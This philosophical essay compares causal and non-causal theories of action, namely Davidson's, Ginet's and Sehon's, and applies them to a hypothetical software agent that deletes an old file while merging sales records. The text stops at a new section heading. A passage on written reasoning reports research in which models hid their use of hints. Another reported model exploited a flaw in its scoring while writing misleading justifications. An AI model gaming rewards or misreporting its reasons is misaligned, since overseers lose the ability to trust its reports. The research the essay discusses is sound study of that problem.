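# Explaining AI behavior by its purpose: the non-causal theories of action of Ginet and Sehon

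## Explaining an action by its cause or by its purpose

The philosophy of action studies what people do, as opposed to what merely happens to them, and how their reasons explain what they do. For some sixty years its dominant view has been the causal theory of action, which holds that a piece of behavior is an action when the agent's reasons or intentions cause it in the right way. A minority of philosophers, the non-causalists, agree that people act for reasons and that these reasons explain their actions, but deny that causing an action is what makes a reason the reason for it. Two Americans, Carl Ginet and Scott Sehon, have each worked out such a theory. Ginet explains an action by the intention that accompanies it, and Sehon by the goal at which the agent directs it. Both had human beings in mind, but people now explain what AI systems do in the same words ("it deleted the file to free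 up space"), and it is not obvious what would make such an explanation true.

### Doing something and having it happen

A woman's head moves forward on a bus. She may have nodded, or the bus may have braked. A theory of action should explain what makes a nod something she did rather than something that happened to her.

The verb "do" is a poor guide to what counts as an action. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* (2002) points out, people cough, blush and thrash about in seizures, and in a thin sense they do these things, though they are passive throughout. A movement is also not an action just because the person brought it about. Someone with a paralyzed left arm can push it with her right. Moving the right arm is an action of hers, while the left arm only goes where the right one pushes it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gives the example of a spider walking across a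 table. The spider controls its legs, and their movements have a purpose for it, but nobody supposes that it weighed its options first. So behavior can have a purpose without anything like deliberation, and much human behavior, such as fingers letting go of a candy wrapper, is no more elaborate than the spider's.

### Davidson's causal theory

The causal theory in its current form goes back to "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", a 1963 paper by the American philosopher Donald Davidson, reprinted in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). At the time many philosophers, influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein, thought that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a later history of the debate, gives Davidson most of the credit for overturning that consensus, so thoroughly that his own view is now often taken to be obviously true.

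Davidson took a reason to be a pair of mental states, a desire and the belief that the action is of the desired kind. He called the desire a "pro attitude", a broad term that also covers duties, habits, principles and passing whims. Someone can have such a desire without judging the action worthwhile. Davidson's example is a man who has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint but never thinks it a good idea, even at the moment he gives in. His reason for drinking it is the yen together with the belief that this is a can of paint.

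A reason of this sort explains an action only under some descriptions. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and alerts a prowler outside. Davidson treats these as four descriptions of one action. The man's wish to have the light on explains why he flipped the switch, but not why he alerted the prowler, because he did not know he was doing that. The event is an action because he did it intentionally under at least one description.

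So far a non-causalist could agree. The disputed step comes next: the desire and the belief explain the action by causing it. Davidson's argument for this starts from a gap. Take a man who exercises, who wants to lose weight, and who thinks that exercise will do it. All three things may be true of him and yet he may be exercising for some other reason, to get out of the house, say. Something has to turn "he exercised *and* he wanted to lose weight" into "he exercised *because* he wanted to lose weight", and Davidson could find nothing but causation to do the job. (The demand that non-causalists find something else is what philosophers call Davidson's challenge.)

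Davidson's opponents thought they could already explain actions without citing causes. One of them, A. I. Melden, described a driver who raises his arm as he approaches a turn. Melden held that we understand the movement once we know that there is a turn ahead, that drivers ought to signal turns, and that raising an arm is how one signals. Davidson replied that these facts show the driver had a reason to raise his arm, but leave open whether he raised it for that reason, since he might have been stretching.

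Another objection was that causes require laws, and no law connects wanting something with doing it (threatened people do not always give in), so wants cannot be causes. Davidson answered with the example of a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* and a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. The first event may well have caused the second, but nobody expects to find a law about events reported on page 5. The relevant law would describe the same two events in quite different terms. In the same way, a desire may cause an action under a law that mentions only nerve cells, not desires or actions. The reason and the brain state can then be one thing under two descriptions, which is why the causal theory has appealed to philosophers who want everyday explanations to be compatible with scientific ones.

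### The climber who lets go

Davidson never claimed that a person acts for a reason whenever a suitable desire and belief cause what he does, and he gave the best-known counterexample himself, in his 1973 paper "Freedom to Act". A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This desire and belief unnerve him, so his hands shake, his grip loosens, and the other man falls.

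The climber's desire and his belief about how to satisfy it together caused him to let go, which is what they gave him reason to do. But he did not let go intentionally; he never chose to let go. Philosophers call cases like this deviant causal chains: an agent's reasons cause the behavior they support, but in a way that keeps it from being an intentional action.

Davidson took an easier case than the climber's from Daniel Bennett. A man shoots at his enemy and misses badly, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The deviation occurs after the man pulls the trigger, so an obvious repair is to require that events unfold roughly as the agent planned. Davidson was not certain that this would work. In the climber's case, the deviation occurs earlier, between his mental states and the movement of his hand. One might add that the desire and belief must first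 produce a further desire, to loosen the grip now, and that this further desire must cause the loosening. Davidson saw that the same problem would recur, because the further desire might have arisen in some freakish way or might itself have unnerved the climber.

So the reason has to cause the action "in the right way", and Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out what the right way is. He still believed that reasons cause actions, but he gave up hope of defining intentional action in causal terms. Other causal theorists have been less willing to leave the right way unspecified, and non-causalists claim that their accounts don't need to specify one.

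### "Because she wanted her shoes" and "in order to get her shoes"

Suppose a woman goes upstairs. Someone explaining why might say "because she wanted her shoes" or "in order to get her shoes". The two answers would be interchangeable in most conversations, but the first suggests that we explain an action by its cause, and the second that we explain it by its purpose.

"She went upstairs because she wanted her shoes" looks like any other causal explanation, with the want coming first and the walk upstairs following. Walden's *Teleological Realism*, a review of Sehon's 2005 book of the same name, shows the likeness by comparing a sentence about Telemachus traveling to Sparta because he wanted to find his father with one about a dam bursting. If the two sentences work the same way, then Telemachus's want caused his journey just as water pressure caused the dam to burst.

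The phrase "in order to get her shoes" refers to an outcome rather than an earlier state. Philosophers call an explanation of this form teleological, from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal. According to Sehon (2008), in *Teleology and Degrees of Freedom*, everyday explanations by reasons really have this form, because they explain behavior by citing the state of affairs toward which the agent was directing it. Sehon's claim does not imply that the future causes the present, and the outcome may never happen. If the shoes are at the cobbler's, the woman will come down empty-handed, but it will still be true that she went upstairs in order to get them.

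Non-causalists therefore treat "in order to" as the basic form and use it to interpret the sentence with "wanted". On their reading, "wanted" specifies her goal and does not name something that caused her to go upstairs. Causal theorists do the reverse. They agree that she went up in order to get her shoes, but they think this means, or at least amounts to, her having had a goal that caused her to go up in the right way. George Wilson, a third non-causalist whose work is close to Sehon's, proposed that a person does something intentionally just when there is something he does it in order to achieve. *Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism*, a set of lecture notes, points out that Davidson would have seen this less as a rival to his theory than as an early stage of it, and would have gone on to analyze "in order to" in terms of causes. Both sides accept that explanations of action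 cite purposes, but they disagree about whether a purpose is ultimately a special kind of cause.

I doubt that the grammar of the two sentences settles anything, since each side can offer a translation. Still, the "in order to" form poses some difficulty for Davidson's version of the causal theory. *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements* (2013) notes that many good explanations mention no mental state ("to get home early", "because she's my sister"), and that some philosophers think it is mere prejudice to insist that these are abbreviations for longer sentences about beliefs and desires. A causal theorist can concede part of this. Some hold only that the "because" in an explanation by reasons is causal, not that the reason itself is a state inside the agent.

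### Three claims a non-causalist might reject

Non-causalists disagree with one another about a good deal. In *Why are people often rational*, a defense of the causal theory, Capraru clarifies these disagreements by dividing Davidson's position into three claims. His example is Amelie, who has two reasons to travel to Chicago, to meet Carol and to meet Steve, but goes only to meet Carol.

*Basic causalism* is the claim that the reasons for which people act cause their actions. On this view, Amelie's reason for going, the chance of meeting Carol, caused her to go.

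*Essential causalism* is the claim that causing the action makes a reason the one the person acted on. On this view, if Amelie went because of Carol rather than Steve, what makes this true is that her reason involving Carol caused her to go.

*Conceptual causalism* holds that the idea of a cause is part of the concept of acting for a reason. On this view, anyone who says that Amelie went in order to meet Carol is already saying something about causes.

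One can hold some of these claims without the others. Suppose every married couple in a village met at the same midsummer dance. The dance helped cause each marriage, but the ceremony is what makes the couples married. Similarly, someone could think that reasons always cause actions (basic causalism) but that something else, such as the agent's goal, makes a reason the one the agent acted on. Essential causalism also doesn't entail conceptual causalism. Water is H₂O, but people talked about water for thousands of years without any chemistry in their concept of it. In the same way, acting for a reason might consist in a kind of causation that isn't part of the ordinary concept.

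On Capraru's reading, Sehon rejects all three claims. Wilson mainly opposed conceptual causalism. He must also reject essential causalism, because he located the operative reason in the irreducible purpose of the action, but he hinted that basic causalism could be right. Ginet rejects both basic and essential causalism for free actions, but is willing to entertain both for actions that are not free. I think he must therefore reject conceptual causalism for all actions, because if even one free action can have a reason that did not cause it, causation is not part of what "acting for a reason" means.

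Because of these differences, proof that desires cause the actions they give us reason to perform would refute Sehon's view and Ginet's view of free actions, but Wilson could accept it without giving up his own.

### A trained system and a deleted file

How any of this applies to a machine depends partly on how the machine comes to behave as it does. A trained system of the kind now in wide use turns text into numbers and calculates from them a score for every fragment of text that could come next. It adds one of the high-scoring fragments to the text and repeats the process. The scores depend on the system's weights, which are typically many billions of numbers. Nobody chooses the weights by hand. They start out more or less random, and training adjusts them. The system predicts a passage of text, and a procedure works out which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error,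 then shifts all the weights slightly that way. This is repeated many times across an enormous quantity of text. Further rounds of training favor outputs that complete a task or that human judges prefer. To make such a system into a software agent, engineers wrap an ordinary program around it. When the system's output contains a command, the program carries it out on a computer and feeds the result back in as more text. Nobody writes a rule such as "delete old files when the disk is full" at any stage.

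Suppose a user asks such an agent to merge a year of sales records into one table. The disk is nearly full. The folder also holds an old file from an earlier project, and the user has said in her instructions that she likes her folders tidy. Halfway through the job, the agent issues a command that deletes the old file.

Deleting the file frees disk space, which the job needs, and leaves the folder tidier, as the user likes. It also changes the folder's time stamp, but that effect doesn't help explain the deletion. One observer says that the agent deleted the file to free up space, another that it did so to keep the folder tidy. The observers seem to disagree, and the causal theory and its rivals differ over what the disagreement is about. For a causal theorist like Davidson, they disagree about which states inside the system produced the command and whether those states produced it in the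 right way, assuming that any of the system's states count as desires or beliefs. For Ginet they would disagree about an intention the agent had while deleting the file, and for Sehon about the goal at which the deletion was directed. All of this assumes that the agent *did* something when the file disappeared, as the woman did when she went upstairs, and that the deletion was not more like a blush, which is involuntary.

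## Ginet: the intention that accompanies the action

Carl Ginet came to non-causalism through his views on free will. He believes that people are morally responsible only for actions that nothing caused. Many philosophers believe that a reason can explain an action only by causing it. Together, these beliefs imply that people do the things they are responsible for without any reason, which is absurd. Ginet avoids this conclusion by denying that a reason must cause the action it explains. He therefore has to say how else a reason could explain an action, and he has defended much the same answer since 1989.

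### The glasses in the friend's room

A woman has left her glasses in a friend's room, where he is now asleep. She wants the glasses, and part of her also wants to wake him because she would like his company, although she knows that he needs the sleep. She goes in, believing that she will both get the glasses and wake him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* adapts this case from Ginet's 1990 book *On Action*. It raises Davidson's challenge again by asking what could make it true that she went in to get her glasses and false that she went in to wake him.

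According to Ginet, she went in to satisfy her desire for the glasses if two conditions hold:

- Before going in, she wanted her glasses.
- While going in, she remembered that desire and intended of her going in that it satisfy the desire, or help to.

On Ginet's view, the other explanation is false if and only if she did not intend her going in to satisfy her desire to wake her friend. She may have been sure that going in would wake him, and even glad of it, without intending to wake him. In general, a person did A in order to satisfy a desire D if, while doing A, the person intended that very action to contribute to satisfying D. Ginet offers this only as a sufficient condition. In the abstract of his 2008 defense, reproduced on PhilArchive, he claims only that certain non-causal conditions suffice for the truth of *some* explanations by reasons.

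The words "of that very action" rule out general intentions. Suppose the woman intends to fetch her glasses at some point this evening, but goes in now because she has heard a crash. She still has the intention as she goes in, but she is not going in for her glasses, and any number of later trips could fulfill that intention. Ginet requires an intention that picks out this particular trip, as if by pointing to it, and assigns it a purpose.

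Such an intention can refer to the action without having produced it. Ginet's conditions mention an earlier desire, a memory of that desire, and an intention that exists at the same time as the action. The desire presumably plays some part in causing the memory, but it need not cause the action. Ginet allows that it may have caused the action too, and denies only that the explanation depends on this.

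### The feeling of making something happen

The two conditions assume that going into the room was something the woman did, and Ginet has a separate account of what makes it an action. He thinks every action either is or begins with a simple mental event, one that does not consist of one mental event causing another. Saying "Shucks!" silently to oneself is an example. When people move their bodies, the simple event is a volition, an act of willing to exert force with some part of the body. If a man pushes a door open, his volition causes his arm to push, and the push causes the door to open. All the causation in Ginet's account of bodily action therefore starts with the volition.

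Ginet counts the volition itself as an action because of how it feels. In a passage quoted on the website Information Philosopher, he says that a simple mental event is an action if and only if it has what he calls the "actish" phenomenal quality, meaning that to the person who has it, it is *as if* she makes the event occur, just when and as it does. The "as if" is important because Ginet does not think that she literally causes her volition, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks nobody could.

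Ginet's account puts a lot of weight on a feeling. A child who steers a racing game with an unplugged controller feels in control of the car and is not. Ginet can handle this case, because the child does press the buttons and the car is too far removed from her volitions. But he also concedes that direct brain stimulation could produce a volition with the actish quality in a person who had no relevant desire or intention. Since Ginet makes the feeling sufficient for action, he has to count the result as something the person did, though not freely or for a reason. An earlier version of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, from 2007, gives the natural objection that the feeling may be a fairly reliable sign of control, but control cannot consist in it.

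Hugh McCann, another non-causalist, replaces the feeling with what he calls intrinsic intentionality. He thinks a decision is by nature an act that a person means to be performing. This doesn't seem to help, because if such events are possible, an electrode could presumably produce them too.

### Why the action must have no cause

In *Reasons Explanation of Action*, a chapter of *On Action*, Ginet (1990) defines a free action as one to which the agent had some alternative right up to the moment it occurred. He holds that every free action must be undetermined, meaning that the earlier state of the world and the laws of nature did not together guarantee it. His opponents replied that reasons explain free actions but can explain only determined events, so a free action can be determined. The condition about intending is his answer to them, since it does not mention laws or guarantees.

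So far this excludes only causes that guarantee their effects. If a desire had made an action seventy percent likely, the agent could still have done something else. But Ginet wants free actions to have no cause at all. He argues that if earlier events merely gave the action a certain probability, then chance determined whether it occurred and the agent did not. *Freedom, Responsibility, and Agency* (Ginet 1997) defends "simple indeterminism", the view that a person determines a simple mental event if the event has the actish quality and earlier events did not determine it. She makes the event occur just by its being her act, without having to do anything further.

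Removing the cause may not remove the luck. If an action with a seventy percent chance of happening is a matter of luck, an action that nothing made likely seems no more under the agent's control, and Ginet again adds only the feeling. A less drastic option is to allow an action a cause that does not guarantee it. Justin Capes has argued that such an action can still meet the usual requirements for free will: the agent could have done otherwise and was the ultimate source of what she did. Someone who agrees with Capes can think that determinism rules out free will and still hold that reasons cause actions.

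The motive also explains why Ginet rejects the causal theory only for free actions and can tolerate it for the rest. Suppose two women go upstairs in order to get their shoes, one freely and the other under an irresistible compulsion. An accompanying intention might make this explanation true of the first woman, while a cause makes it true of the second. That is an odd result, because ordinary speakers notice no change of meaning between the two cases.

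### Clarke's objection and Ginet's replies

Ginet's most persistent critic has been Randolph Clarke. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Clarke argues in his 2003 book *Libertarian Accounts of Free Will* that control over one's actions is causal, and that explaining an action by a reason requires "a certain sort of causal connection" between having the reason and acting.

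The difficulty appears if we add to the story of the glasses that the woman's desire for them did nothing to bring about her going in, while her desire to wake her friend, of which she was fully aware, did. Both of Ginet's conditions still hold, since she wanted her glasses and, while going in, intended of her going in that it satisfy this desire. But causal theorists such as Alfred Mele deny that she went in for her glasses.

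Ginet answered Clarke's criticisms in 2008. Clarke (2010), in *Because She Wanted To*, replied that the answer does not adequately address the main problems of the account. In 2016 Ginet defended the account again without changing its condition. He still held that if the woman intended of her action that it contribute to satisfying her desire, then she did it in order to satisfy that desire, and that this does not entail that the desire caused the action.

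Ginet is right about the entailment, but Clarke can grant it. They disagree about whether the condition is enough to make the explanation true, and pointing out that it involves no cause only restates the feature Clarke objects to. A case of self-deception can resolve the dispute, because people have firm opinions about the agent's reason in such a case. Suppose the woman is lonely and a little ashamed of it. She tells herself that she is going in for her glasses, and she sincerely intends her going in to get her the glasses. Her friends say that she went in to wake him and was kidding herself. On Ginet's conditions, she went in for the glasses, and her friends are wrong unless she also intended to wake him.

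Ginet could reply that she did intend to wake him, without admitting it to herself. This is plausible, but something must make it true that she had this hidden intention, since she neither felt it nor avowed it. The obvious evidence for it is that loneliness got her out of her chair. If having the intention consists in being moved in this way, Ginet's account relies on causation after all. If it doesn't, he needs some other account of what the hidden intention is. His reply therefore shows that a non-causal condition can be stated without contradiction and can separate one reason from another in ordinary cases, but not that it picks out the right reason when what moves a person differs from what she intends.

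McCann, who agrees with Ginet about causes, has a related worry. A person can have an intention about what she is doing and fail to carry it out, so an account like Ginet's has to add that the agent puts the intention into effect. The most natural way to do this is to say that the intention causes the action. Capraru notes that a follower of Ginet could say that intentions cause actions while desires do not. But Ginet could not accept this for free actions, which in his view must have no causes of any kind.

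Some of the other objections seem easier to meet. Ginet's condition requires the woman to have an intention about one of her own desires, but she might have been thinking only about her glasses. A small change would fix this. The condition could leave out the desire and require only that she intend of her going in that it get her the glasses. Another objection is that she may also have a reason for forming the intention, and if a further intention has to explain why she formed it, a regress threatens. In 2008 Ginet offered an account of decisions, similar to McCann's, on which the purpose is part of what the person decides, so the woman decides to go in *for the sake of getting her glasses*. But people often decide after weighing a dozen considerations, and it is hard to believe that the content of the decision includes every consideration that counted.

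Ginet's 2016 paper also addresses the worry that actions done for reasons may often not meet his condition. A driver who changes gear during a conversation has a reason for doing so, but she may not be remembering any desire or have any intention about that particular hand movement. Such cases do not refute the condition, which Ginet offers only as sufficient, but they mean that much of what people do for reasons may need a different explanation.

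### The conditions applied to a software agent

Current software agents usually write out some reasoning before they issue a command, because developers train them to. Suppose the agent that deleted an old file while merging sales records included in its reasoning the sentence "The disk is almost full, so I'll remove the old export to make room", and then immediately issued the command to delete the file. How much of what Ginet requires is present in this case?

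Ginet requires an earlier desire. For the AI agent, the closest candidates are the user's instructions, which are part of its input, and any lasting tendencies that training has built into its weights. Whether either counts as a desire is a large question, but suppose for now that the agent wanted both to free up space and to keep the folder tidy, as the woman wanted both her glasses and her friend's company.

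The requirement that the agent remember the desire seems easy to meet, because the earlier text remains part of the input while the system produces each new fragment. When the system produces the command, the line about the full disk is still there word for word, and human memory is seldom so exact. However, text in the input can have almost no influence on the calculation, and in that case "remember" would be too strong a word.

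The intention is harder to find. The sentence about making room has the right form, since it mentions the deletion and gives it a purpose. But it was complete before the command began, so it looks more like a plan than an intention held during the action. It also describes a kind of command rather than a particular one. If a typing error made the first attempt fail and the agent issued the command again, the sentence would fit both attempts equally well. One could say that its position in the text ties it to whichever command comes next. That may be good enough for practical purposes, but the link is weaker than the one between the woman and the trip she is making.

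The alternative is some internal state, a pattern among the numbers that the system computes while producing the command, which would at least be simultaneous with the action. Researchers do try to identify attitudes from such patterns, but Ginet would need a pattern that amounts to intending that *this* deletion free up space, not just one that represents disk space. Researchers would normally determine what a pattern amounts to by altering it and observing how the output changes. Ginet can accept that as a way of finding out what patterns of this type generally do. But it is hard to say what would make a pattern an intention about this particular command if it contributed nothing to the command.

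### Written reasoning and what moved the answer

A philosopher invented the woman who goes in for her glasses but is moved by her loneliness. Researchers can set up similar cases with language models and count how often they happen. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. The researchers took the cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint, and checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged using it. On average, the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 percent of these cases, and that of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, in 39 percent.

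The same researchers also trained a model in artificial settings where it could earn reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It learned to exploit the flaw more than 99 percent of the time, but in most settings this appeared in its reasoning less than 2 percent of the time. The reasoning often contained an elaborate argument for the wrong answer instead.

Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The hints were also easy to use. Later in 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, ran a similar test with harder hints and reported the results in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. When a model had to reason in writing to use a hint, that reasoning nearly always revealed the hint. Deleting a file takes little reasoning, so the case of the agent with the full disk is probably closer to the easy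 hints than to the hard ones.

A causal theorist will take these results to show that written reasoning often leaves out the real reason. It is less clear what Ginet should say about them. Suppose that the sentences in the reasoning *are* the model's intentions. Then a model that switches to answer C because of the professor's opinion, but writes three paragraphs of chemistry in support of C, chose C for the chemistry. The professor's opinion caused the answer, but on Ginet's account, causing an action isn't what makes something the agent's reason for it. On this view, a developer could also change a model's reasons just by training it to write more respectable sentences, even if everything else about its choices stayed the same. Hardly anyone who reads a model's reasoning to find out why it acted would accept that.

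Suppose instead that the sentences only report an intention located elsewhere in the system. Then they can be false, as one would want. But Chen and colleagues tested the sentences by comparing them with what changed the answer, which shows what caused the answer, not what the model intended. Someone who follows Ginet would need another way to find the intention, and Ginet does not supply one for machines. This is less of a problem with people, because a person usually knows what she intends and can say so. It is unclear whether what a trained system writes can be trusted in the same way.

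### Software without the feeling or the freedom

The discussion so far has left out the actish quality. If the agent feels nothing when it produces a command, then on Ginet's account it performed no simple mental action, and so it did not delete the file, except in roughly the sense that a thermostat turns off a boiler. The condition about intending also fails, because there was no action for an intention to be about. If we can't tell whether the agent feels anything, we also don't know whether it has ever acted. Asking it would not help much, because it learned to write from people who have the feeling and often describe it, so it could describe the feeling without having it.

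One could drop the feeling, keep the intention, and perhaps count any command the agent issues under the right kind of intention as something the agent does. This would be reasonable, but Ginet did not propose it, and it would need a new way to distinguish a command the agent issues from an output that merely occurs.

Ginet's reasons for wanting uncaused action do not apply to software. Given the same weights and the same text, the calculation yields the same scores, apart from small differences in how hardware rounds numbers. The surrounding program then either takes the highest-scoring fragment or uses a random number to pick among the high-scoring ones. In the first case earlier events determined the output, and in the second Ginet's complaint about nature's dice applies almost literally. Either way, the deletion could not be a free action in his sense, and he is prepared to accept a causal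 account like Davidson's for actions that are not free. A non-causal explanation of why the agent deleted the file therefore needs an argument that does not depend on free will.

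## Sehon: the goal that makes most sense of the behavior

Scott Sehon's case against the causal theory does not require actions to be uncaused. Stoutland's *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, a critical essay on Sehon's 2005 book *Teleological Realism*, reports that Sehon expects physical science to supply a complete causal history of human behavior. Sehon also thinks that people can act freely even if earlier events determined everything they do. He denies only that explaining an action by its purpose describes part of that causal history. An onlooker can't see an action's goal, so Sehon has to explain how anyone can tell what it was.

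### Four principles

Sehon begins with natural science, where observations alone never settle which theory to believe. His favorite example is Bertrand Russell's hypothesis that the universe popped into existence five minutes ago, with everything in place as if it had a long past. No observation contradicts this. People reject it because it leaves a vast number of coincidences unexplained, and Sehon turns their reason into a principle of simplicity:

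- **(S)** Of two theories, it is unreasonable to believe the one that leaves significantly more mysteries unexplained.

Theories about people have to satisfy (S) as well, but Sehon thinks they need something more. Take a ten-year-old, Josephine, who has just gone upstairs. Someone could claim that she did it in order to get to France, or in the hope of becoming Pope. Given strange enough beliefs and desires, either claim would fit everything that anyone saw her do. We dismiss such claims, Sehon argues, because they make no sense of her as a person. Hence a second principle:

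- **(R)** Of two theories of an agent, it is unreasonable to believe the one on which the agent is significantly less rational.

Two aspects of rationality matter most here, and Sehon gives each its own principle:

- **(R1)** Agents act in ways suited to achieving their goals, given their circumstances, what they know, and their mental states.
- **(R2)** Agents have goals that are of value, again given their circumstances, what they know, and their mental states.

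An explanation can do well on one of these and badly on the other. Suppose we say that Josephine went upstairs to get to France. This fails on R1, because going upstairs is a very poor way to get there. It is a fairly good way to wear out the stair carpet, but it is hard to see why she would want a worn carpet, so explaining her behavior by that goal fails on R2.

Sehon adapted (R) from Davidson's principle of charity. Davidson argued that we can't interpret someone, or credit her with beliefs and desires at all, unless we find her, by our own standards, mostly consistent, mostly right about the world and mostly in favor of good things. Past a certain point, attributing more confusion to her leaves less for her to be confused about. Sehon keeps this principle but drops Davidson's claim that reasons are causes. Davidson held both views and saw no conflict between them, so accepting (R) does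 not commit anyone to non-causalism. A causal theorist can treat (R) as a good method for finding out which desire caused the action.

### Josephine's shoes

In Sehon's story, a friend comes to the door and asks Josephine to come out to play. She starts to run outside, her father calls out that she needs shoes and that they are upstairs, and she goes upstairs. If her goal is to get her shoes, going upstairs is sensible, and the value of the shoes to her is obvious.

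Then she comes down barefoot, carrying a favorite toy. When her father reminds her about the shoes, she says she didn't hear him. Sehon concludes that she went up for the toy, applying the same principles to more evidence. Coming back with a toy would be oddly inept if she had gone up for shoes, but it is what one would expect if she never heard about the shoes and wanted her toy. (S) is needed here too. Without it, one could claim that she did fetch her shoes and that they turned into a toy on the way down, which would make her behavior rational but violate the laws of physics.

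Sehon does not discuss a third possibility, that Josephine went up for her shoes, saw the toy, forgot about the shoes, and then made an excuse. This makes her a little less rational than the theory on which she never heard her father, but (R) only counts against theories that make an agent *significantly* less rational, and ten-year-olds forget things. (R) excludes the Pope and France, but it won't always decide between two ordinary explanations, and here her father would have to draw on what he knows about her.

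### What she would have done otherwise

An explanation by purpose also implies what a person would have done in other circumstances. If Josephine went up for her shoes, then she would have gone to the kitchen had she believed they were there, and straight outside had she believed she was already wearing them. In *Free Will and Action Explanation*, Sehon (2016) made such statements, called counterfactuals, a third consideration in judging explanations, alongside the suitability of the action and the value of the goal. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his general test is that if an agent was directing her behavior at a goal, then, other things equal, she would have done something else if the goal had required it.

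Sehon uses counterfactuals to explain why blushing isn't an action. Suppose someone tells an embarrassing story about him and he blushes. Blushing usually does him no good, and even if it won him some sympathy, he would still have blushed in a situation where it didn't help him. So behavior can serve a person's interests without being directed at serving them.

The same test answers an objection that Simkulet raises in *Free Will and Action Explanation*, a review of the 2016 book. Scott's laptop warranty is about to expire, and he believes that pouring coffee over the laptop will get him a new one. Before he does anything, a man named Black bumps his elbow and the coffee spills. The spill suits Scott's goal, but he didn't act, and Simkulet thinks that only the causal chain can show that he didn't. Yet the coffee would have spilled even if the warranty had run out the day before, so the spill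 fails the test for the same reason as the blush. Simkulet could respond that this counterfactual is true only because Black's bump caused the spill. That response belongs to a wider dispute about what makes claims of purpose true.

A rock fails because it is not an agent, whereas a blush is something that happens to an agent. Nothing explains why obeying the laws of physics would be of value to a rock, even though a rock credited with that single desire would always act in ways perfectly suited to it. Sehon adds that an agent needs a complex set of goals, which he calls a life.

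In 2005 Sehon also used counterfactuals to show that explanations by purpose are not causal explanations in disguise. According to Walden, he held that "Telemachus traveled to Sparta in order to find his father" implies two things:

- If Telemachus had not had the goal of finding his father, he would not have gone to Sparta.
- If finding his father had required going to Troy instead, he would have gone to Troy.

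Sehon thinks that "his desire to find his father caused him to go to Sparta" implies something like the first statement but nothing like the second. Walden doubts that the second is part of the explanation at all, since someone who asks why Telemachus went to *Sparta* learns nothing from hearing that he would have gone anywhere. But the second statement does exclude something. A man who would have gone to Sparta no matter where his father might be was not going there to find him. (It also needs the qualification "other things equal", because Josephine would not have walked ten miles for her shoes.)

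A causal theorist has a better answer. If Telemachus's desire and his belief that Sparta was the place to ask together caused his journey, then had he believed this of Troy instead, the same desire would normally have led him there. The causal theory therefore supports the second counterfactual nearly as well as Sehon's does. Stoutland goes further and thinks that to say what a person would not have done without a certain goal is already to talk about what produced the behavior.

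### What beliefs and desires are for

Sehon has to explain why people mention beliefs and desires so often when they explain actions, if they are not citing causes. In one of his examples, Steve went to a coffee shop because he wanted to work without interruptions from students. On Sehon's account, the speaker mentions what Steve wanted in order to identify his goal, and perhaps to indicate why he valued that goal. Beliefs matter because both (R1) and (R2) are relative to the agent's mental states. Josephine's trip upstairs suits her goal because she believes her shoes are there. Stoutland quotes Sehon as saying in 2005 that an agent's *reason* is whatever makes the goal valuable from the agent's perspective. Josephine's reason for fetching her shoes would then be something like the fact that she can't go out to play without them.

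Sehon thinks beliefs and desires are real. But he doubts that each of them corresponds neatly to a brain state that could make a leg move, and he thinks everyday explanations don't assume that they do. When a woman walks to the cooler to get a beer, we can suppose that some stimulus set off a chain of events in her brain and nervous system that moved her legs. Someone who says that she went to get a beer is answering a different question, about what she was trying to accomplish. Sehon isn't proposing a second, noncausal force that also moves her legs.

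Stoutland objects that many actions have no goal of this sort. He waves to a friend across the street because the friend waved to him, comforts a child who has fallen off her bicycle, and swims in the morning because he enjoys it. He says that none of these actions is a means to some future state of affairs. The lecture notes in *Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism* raise a similar problem for Wilson about actions done for their own sake.

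Sehon might reply as he does in another case, where Hayden shucked corn because his father told him to. Sehon rewrites this explanation as "in order to fulfill his father's request". Similarly, he could say that Stoutland waved in order to return a greeting. Stoutland thinks that such paraphrases distort the explanation, and he has a point about the swim, because "he swam in order to be swimming" explains nothing. But (R2) still applies to the swim, since we understand it by seeing what is good about swimming. Sehon could allow that in some cases the value of the activity fully explains the behavior, but then his formula about a goal toward which behavior is directed would be a little too narrow.

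### Direction as a basic fact

George Wilson wrote of agents directing their behavior before Sehon did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wilson and Ginet both based explanations by reasons on the intention a person has in acting, but in 1989 Wilson also explained what such an intention is. For Wilson, to say that someone intended an act to achieve something is to say that they *directed* the act at that objective.

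Sehon's formula is nearly the same as Wilson's, but they differ over what the agent must have in mind. According to the lecture notes, an intention in Wilson's sense involves consciously directing a movement at an objective. Sehon's principles do not mention consciousness. This helps him explain the driver who changes gear during a conversation, a hard case for Ginet. Sehon can say that changing gear suits her goal of getting up the hill, that this goal is of value to her, and that she wouldn't have changed gear on a level road.

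In his 2005 book, Sehon doubts that the notion of directing behavior at a goal can be defined in other terms. He compares it to causation, which philosophers have arguably never defined either, though few of them conclude that nothing causes anything. Walden finds the comparison unfair. He argues that we put up with an undefined notion of causation because we can't do without it, and that this reason doesn't apply to a newly proposed notion.

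People explained one another's behavior by its purposes long before there were philosophers of action, so calling purposes "newly proposed" is not quite right. Walden's worry is really that we could do without *irreducible* purposes if desires and beliefs, as causes, would explain behavior just as well. Sehon treats direction as basic mainly because he thinks every attempt to reduce it to causes, including one by Alfred Mele, fails.

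Sehon also does not explain why human beings reliably conform to (R1) and (R2). He calls this a brute fact and concedes that, other things equal, a theory that derived it from physical science would be better than his. Stoutland also rejects the reduction to physical science, but he sees no mystery here because he does not think everyday explanations need outside support.

### Löhrer and the most valuable goal

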